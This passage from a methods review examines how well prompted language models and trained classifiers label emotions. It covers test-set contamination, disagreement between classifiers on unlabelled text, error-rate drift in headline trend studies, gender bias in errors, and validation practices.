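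Surprise remained difficult to classify even when the prompt included definitions, rules and examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an F1 of .30 for it, and the best open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, had .03. The native encoders scored .10 or below. The corpus has 54 examples of surprise, and its convention for the label covers missing video calls, so there may not be enough evidence for any model to learn what the annotators meant.

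Evidence from larger corpora is mixed. Piccolo and colleagues cite a comparison by Meinert and Koufakou in which a zero-shot Llama model scored below a fine-tuned RoBERTa on a benchmark of several emotion datasets. Giving Llama a few examples closed the gap on only some of the datasets. A direct test would give a current model only the label names, then GoEmotions' guidelines, then the guidelines with examples, and compare each score with that of a native model trained on the full corpus.

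Examples in the prompt helped only modestly in a test where each writer had chosen their own emotion label. *Fluent but Unfeeling* collected about 33,700 Reddit posts for the EXPRESS dataset, masked the words that writers had used for their own emotions (251 different words in all), and asked 14 language models to restore them. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, found the exact word 31% of the time with no examples, 35% with four random examples and 36% with the four most similar posts. RoBERTa, a far smaller model, scored 32% without any instructions, presumably because it was pre-trained to fill in missing words.

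The models also used "anxious", "grateful" and "overwhelmed" more often than the writers, who preferred plainer words such as "happy", "scared" and "sad".

An answer can score low on EXPRESS and still be reasonable. Three experts judged 213 posts for which GPT-4o and the writer had chosen clearly different emotions, without knowing which word came from whom. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. The experts often disagreed, so either word would presumably fit many of the posts. In those cases, no prompt could reliably recover the writer's choice.

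Asking a model to reason before answering doesn't solve the problem either. On EXPRESS, it lowered exact matches by about 4 points on average across the seven models tested this way. Zhang and Yu compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning for five newer models on two emotion corpora, and reasoning raised macro-F1 in only three of the ten comparisons. One would expect this if the models lack knowledge of the annotators' habits, because they can't work those out from a single text.

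### Contamination

Most emotion corpora are public, so a language model may have trained on the test texts. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes contamination ranging from information about a benchmark to the test data with its labels. The texts alone would probably help little, since a Reddit comment doesn't include its GoEmotions label. Training on labelled texts would be a bigger problem, because the model's "zero-shot" score would then partly be an in-corpus score.

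There is little direct evidence about contamination in emotion corpora. Piccolo and colleagues say they cannot rule it out for their ten datasets. Their GoEmotions results make wholesale memorisation seem unlikely, because the labels have been public since 2020 and the three best zero-shot systems still scored 18 to 22 points below the native encoder. But a model could have memorised the 28 original labels without connecting them to a question about four emotions. Strands Decider 2B did better on GoEmotions than the larger systems, and its developers have not documented its training data. It may have learned a similar convention for joy elsewhere or trained on similar data.

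*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes one of several indirect tests, which uses the order of the examples. If the order in a published file is arbitrary, a model that has never trained on the file should give that order no higher probability than any other. If a researcher shuffles the file 999 times and the model gives the published order a higher probability than every shuffled one, this is strong evidence of contamination, because it would happen by chance once in 1,000 times. The test needs the model's probabilities for whole texts, which many commercial services don't provide, and it doesn't work for a file sorted by emotion.

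Another way to check for data contamination is to mix an original test text with slightly altered versions and ask the model to pick out the original. *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) develops such a test and reports that an alternative method is ineffective for short outputs and classification tasks, a category that includes emotion labelling.

None of these tests can rule out contamination of a corpus. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), memorisation tests found almost no memorisation of two very famous data tables, although other results pointed to contamination. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) warns more generally that methods that don't search the training data have proved ineffective at detecting contamination accurately.

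An easier check for contamination is to compare results on older and newer corpora. Llama 3.3 70B came out in December 2024, before several corpora in Klinger's collection were published, including BRIGHTER. If contamination explained the model's success, its score relative to the native models should be lower on the newer corpora. The comparison would be rough, because older and newer corpora also differ in their texts and labels.

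Only new texts can convincingly rule out contamination. Researchers could collect Reddit comments written after the model's training ended, have annotators label them under GoEmotions' guidelines, and test both the prompted model and a native model trained on the old corpus. Suppose the prompted model falls from .60 on the old test set to .50 on the new one, and the native model from .65 to .62. The native model's 3-point loss shows roughly how much harder the new comments are, so the other 7 points of the prompted model's loss would suggest contamination. If both fell by 3 points, contamination probably didn't inflate the prompted model's original score.

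## What happens when classifiers are applied to unlabelled text

Most people who use an emotion classifier have no labels for their own texts. They want to know, for example, whether headlines have become angrier or whether patients' reviews express more fear than anger, and they treat the classifier's output as the measurement. Without labels they can't calculate an F1 score, but they can run several classifiers on the same texts and see whether the outputs match.

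### Agreement between models

Klinger applied classifiers to 2,000 random unlabelled texts from each of seven sources. These were two collections of requests to chatbots, English novels, headlines from the Australian broadcaster ABC and from HuffPost, drug reviews, and Reddit posts, many from mental-health communities. The classifiers included the 39 XLM-R models trained on single corpora, "domain models" trained on one kind of text, the general model trained on all the human-labelled corpora, a public classifier by Jochen Hartmann, and six prompted language models.

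Klinger measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The correction for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from another task. Two people judged whether each of 100 Reddit comments was relevant to age. They agreed on 98, yet kappa was zero. The figures imply that one person accepted every comment and the other rejected two, which makes chance agreement 98% as well.

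| Models compared on the new texts | Kappa |
|---|---|
| single-corpus models with each other | .07 |
| general model with single-corpus models | .15 |
| general model with domain models | .25 |
| general model with language models | .28 |
| general model with Hartmann's classifier | .30 |
| language models with each other | .49 |

Klinger's kappa of .07 doesn't show whether the single-corpus models rank texts differently or only flag very different numbers of them, because kappa depends on thresholds. Öhman and Koufakou's fear heads, for example, flagged 70.8% and 7.6% of the same texts. Even if two such heads ranked the texts in the same order, they would agree on only 36.8% of them, the 7.6% that both flag and the 29.2% that neither does. Chance agreement is 32.4%, so their kappa would still be .07.

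The classifiers flag different numbers of headlines as emotional. The general model assigns no emotion to 69% of the ABC headlines, compared with 23% for Llama 3.3 70B and 1% for the domain model for news. A researcher could report that most of these headlines are neutral or that almost none are, depending on the model.

Hemmatian and colleagues tested how much of the disagreement comes from such differences in frequency. They ran three public classifiers, including Hartmann's, on 60,551 Reddit posts about social groups. Kappa between pairs of classifiers ranged from .01 to .33, and the classifier trained on GoEmotions labelled 83% of the posts neutral. When they equalised how often the classifiers assigned each label, kappa rose to between .09 and .43, so frequency explains part of the disagreement but leaves much of it unexplained. Hartmann's classifier and the GoEmotions one agreed most,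 but both learned partly from Reddit comments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between models with no shared training source.

The language models agree with each other most, but the same caution applies because they learned from similar text and received the same label names. Three of the four that Inoshita and colleagues tested chose neutral less often than human raters did, so language models can agree with each other and still be wrong.

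Cross-corpus tests predict which models will agree on new texts. Across the 39 single-corpus models, Klinger found a rank correlation of .89 between a model's average transfer ratio and its average agreement with the others. For particular pairs of models, the correlation was only .45. A user can therefore use the grid to avoid a model that tends to disagree with the others, but, as Klinger warns, "agreement is not correctness". The general model agrees with the single-corpus models more than they agree with each other, yet its macro-F1 on Klinger's 300 hand-labelled texts was only .35. Its scores on individual sources ranged from .19 to .35, though each presumably rests on a few dozen texts.

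### Comparisons that change direction

Many researchers care less about the level of an emotion than about whether one collection expresses more of it than another. A classifier's errors do not always cancel out in such a comparison, even though it makes errors in both collections. Using held-out texts from BRIGHTER, GoEmotions and XED, Öhman and Koufakou compared each pair of corpora on the average score for each of five emotions, with each of their three heads in turn. In 8 of the 15 comparisons, which corpus scored higher depended on the head.

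A constant shift in log-odds alone can cause such a reversal. In this invented example, each collection has two texts, and head B's log-odds for fear are 3 higher than head A's on every text.

| | Collection 1 | Average | Collection 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | .02 and .50 | .26 | .12 and .18 | .15 |
| Head B | .27 and .95 | .61 | .73 and .82 | .77 |

The two heads rank the four texts in the same order, but collection 1 scores higher for fear under head A and collection 2 scores higher under head B. This happens because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability most when the probability crosses the middle of the scale. The shift from head A to head B adds .61 and .64 to the probabilities for the texts in collection 2, but only .25 and .45 to those in collection 1, where one text starts near 0 and the other ends near 1.

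Öhman and Koufakou removed this effect by pooling the texts of both collections, replacing each score with its percentile rank and comparing the average ranks. In the example, the two collections then tie. In the real data, five of the eight reversals disappeared. In the other three, the XED head put the two collections in the opposite order from the other two heads. For example, BRIGHTER's texts rank higher for fear than XED's by .082 under the BRIGHTER head and .069 under the GoEmotions head (on a scale from 0 to 1), but lower by .026 under the XED head. All three cases involve XED's subtitles, so the XED head may differ because it was trained on that kind of text.

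To rule this out, they compared SemEval-2018's 6,837 tweets from 2016 with its 4,144 from 2017, which none of the heads had trained on. For surprise, the 2016 tweets rank higher than the 2017 tweets under the BRIGHTER head (+.024, 95% interval .012 to .036) and lower under the XED head (−.015, 95% interval −.026 to −.004). The GoEmotions head shows practically no difference.

The differences are small, about two percentile points, and surprise was the only one of five emotions with clear results in opposite directions. The intervals are also not corrected for the 15 results examined, and XED's would probably include zero after a strict correction. But the gap between the two heads, .039, is large compared with either margin of error, so their results do differ. Converting scores to ranks did not help here. The average raw scores were slightly higher in 2016 under all three heads, and the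 reversal appeared only in the ranks.

Human annotators marked surprise slightly more often in the 2016 tweets, by .003, but the interval runs from −.005 to .012, so their labels are compatible with a small difference in either direction. Even a clear difference would show only which collection has more of what SemEval's annotators called surprise, and BRIGHTER's and XED's annotators may each have meant something else by the term.

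The classifiers agree more on other conclusions. All three heads rank the 2017 tweets higher for joy. In the ABC headlines, Klinger's general model and news model disagree completely about how many have no emotion, but they find nearly the same decline in fear and anger between 2003 and 2021 (3.1 and 3.2 percentage points per decade). In negative drug reviews, both the general model and the domain model find more fear than anger, although their percentages are unreliable. The general model finds fear in 46% of these reviews and anger in 14%, while the domain model finds 27% and 3%.

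### Anger and fear in 23 million headlines

Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022), in *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, applied Hartmann's classifier to 23 million headlines from 47 news outlets popular in the United States. The classifier's training texts included tweets, Reddit comments, self-reports and television dialogue. Between 2000 and 2019, the share of headlines it labelled as anger rose by 104% and the share labelled as fear by 150%.

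The validation by Rozado and colleagues was unusually thorough. Crowd workers labelled 5,353 random headlines, and the classifier matched 39% of the labels, with a weighted F1 of .36 and a kappa of .16. It did no better than chance on surprise, so the researchers dropped that emotion. Pairs of human raters agreed on only 36% of headlines, also with a kappa of .16, so the researchers concluded that the model was mostly on par with people.

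They argued that a classifier this inaccurate can still measure trends, because errors average out over hundreds of thousands of headlines a year. In a simulation with the classifier's measured error rates, 100 headlines a year were too few to recover an artificial trend, but 10,000 were enough for every emotion except surprise.

The simulation assumes that the error rates stay the same from year to year. The share of texts that a classifier labels as fearful depends on its recall and on its false positive rate, the share of other texts that it wrongly labels as fearful:

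share labelled fearful = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Suppose 10% of headlines are fearful every year and recall is always 40%. If the false positive rate rises from 4% to 8%, perhaps because more headlines mention wars and epidemics in a neutral tone, the share labelled fearful rises from 7.6% to 11.2%. That is a 47% increase with no change in fear, and collecting more headlines would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The problem can remain even if the classifier agrees with human raters as well as they agree with each other, because different people's errors partly cancel out, while one classifier repeats the same error on every similar headline.

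The trends Rozado and colleagues reported may still be real. They found similar trends in the 18 outlets with headlines from every year, so a changing mix of outlets doesn't explain them. But the mix of topics can change within an outlet. In HuffPost, the share of headlines that Klinger's general model labels as fear or anger rose from 12% in 2012 to 38% in 2022. With the mix of sections held constant, that share rose only from 23% to 30%. Comparing the classifier's errors on early and late headlines in the labelled sample would show more directly whether the error rates had changed.

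### Errors that differ between groups

Error rates can also differ between groups of writers. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers recognised posts as positive or negative, using 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where writers tag their posts with their own mood. Word lists, trained classifiers and language models all made more errors on men's posts. Human readers of the enISEAR descriptions also misjudged men's emotions more often than women's (27.8% against 23.6%).

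If a classifier misses a share e of women's sad posts and e + Δ of men's, and both groups are equally sad, women will appear sadder by

(1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

With e = .30 and Δ = .10, the apparent difference is 17%. Smirnov and colleagues found apparent differences of up to 50%, and the difference was above 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood. These figures compare a group of only women with a group of only men. If the share of women in a group rises from 40% to 60%, the same error rates produce an apparent increase of only 3%, so a changing gender mix alone is unlikely to create a large trend.

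### How other applied studies validate their labels

Validation results vary widely. In *Disaster Emotion*, Kim, Stream and Lee (2026) applied a classifier trained on tweets to 12 news articles about selfish behaviour in disasters. The classifier matched two coders' agreed labels on 72% of 50 passages, with a kappa of .68. This is far better than Rozado and colleagues' result, but with 50 passages the true accuracy could plausibly be from 60% to 84%, and each emotion had fewer than five passages on average.

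*Attention, sentiments and emotions towards emerging climate technologies on Twitter* compared several classifiers with each other and with 400 hand-labelled tweets before choosing one. The annotators and the classifiers both labelled 63% of the tweets neutral. This suggests that the classifiers' overall share of neutral tweets is about right, but it doesn't show that they picked the same tweets as the annotators. The five annotators also agreed poorly with each other (a kappa of .19).

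Other researchers check one method against another. *Partisan and Geographic Variation in Emotional Responses to COVID-19 Vaccination* validates emotion scores from a word list against a trained classifier and Llama 3.3 on 28,075 posts. A sample that large gives a precise estimate of agreement, but the comparison can't reveal errors that all three methods share.

In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) used a GoEmotions classifier to show that companion chatbots mirror their users' emotions. In the main text, they report human checks of the transcribed conversations and of the coding of chatbots' replies to abuse, but not of the emotion labels. Such a check would matter because a reply usually shares its topic with the message before it. A classifier that relied on topic words would find the same emotion in both, even if the chatbot had answered an angry message calmly.

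### Checks before applied use

The most useful check is to label a random sample of the new texts, drawn from every period or group in the comparison. Besides showing whether the classifier works at all, the sample gives its recall and false positive rate, which can correct the measured share:

true share = (share labelled fearful − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example with constant fear, the correction gives (.112 − .08) / (.40 − .08), or 10%, in the later period and 10% in the earlier one. It fails when recall is close to the false positive rate, as for surprise in the headlines, because the classifier's decisions then carry almost no information. It also needs a fairly large labelled sample. If 10% of 300 labelled texts are fearful, a measured recall of .40 is based on 30 texts and has a margin of error of about .18.

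Researchers can use the same labels to check the classifier's ranking and to recalibrate the classifier. Öhman and Koufakou recommend starting recalibration with a constant shift, but one constant for the whole collection will not correct errors that differ between periods or groups.

Sometimes a small sample labelled by people is a better basis for a conclusion than a classifier's labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses on 37 annotation tasks, one of them emotion, and compared conclusions drawn from language models' labels with those drawn from human labels. The best models tested, which newer ones have since overtaken, led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, most often when the result was close to the threshold for significance. Using only 100 human labels produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared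 with 30 to 40% when uncorrected model labels were added. However, small samples miss many real differences, and statistical corrections that combined both types of label also reduced false positives but missed more real effects.

Finally, researchers can repeat the analysis with models trained on different corpora, preferably chosen in advance. Baumann and colleagues found that someone free to pick among their models and prompts could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no effect. Reporting every model's result prevents such selection and shows which conclusions depend on the training corpus. For the SemEval tweets, the results would support a claim that the 2017 collection is more joyful, but no claim about surprise.
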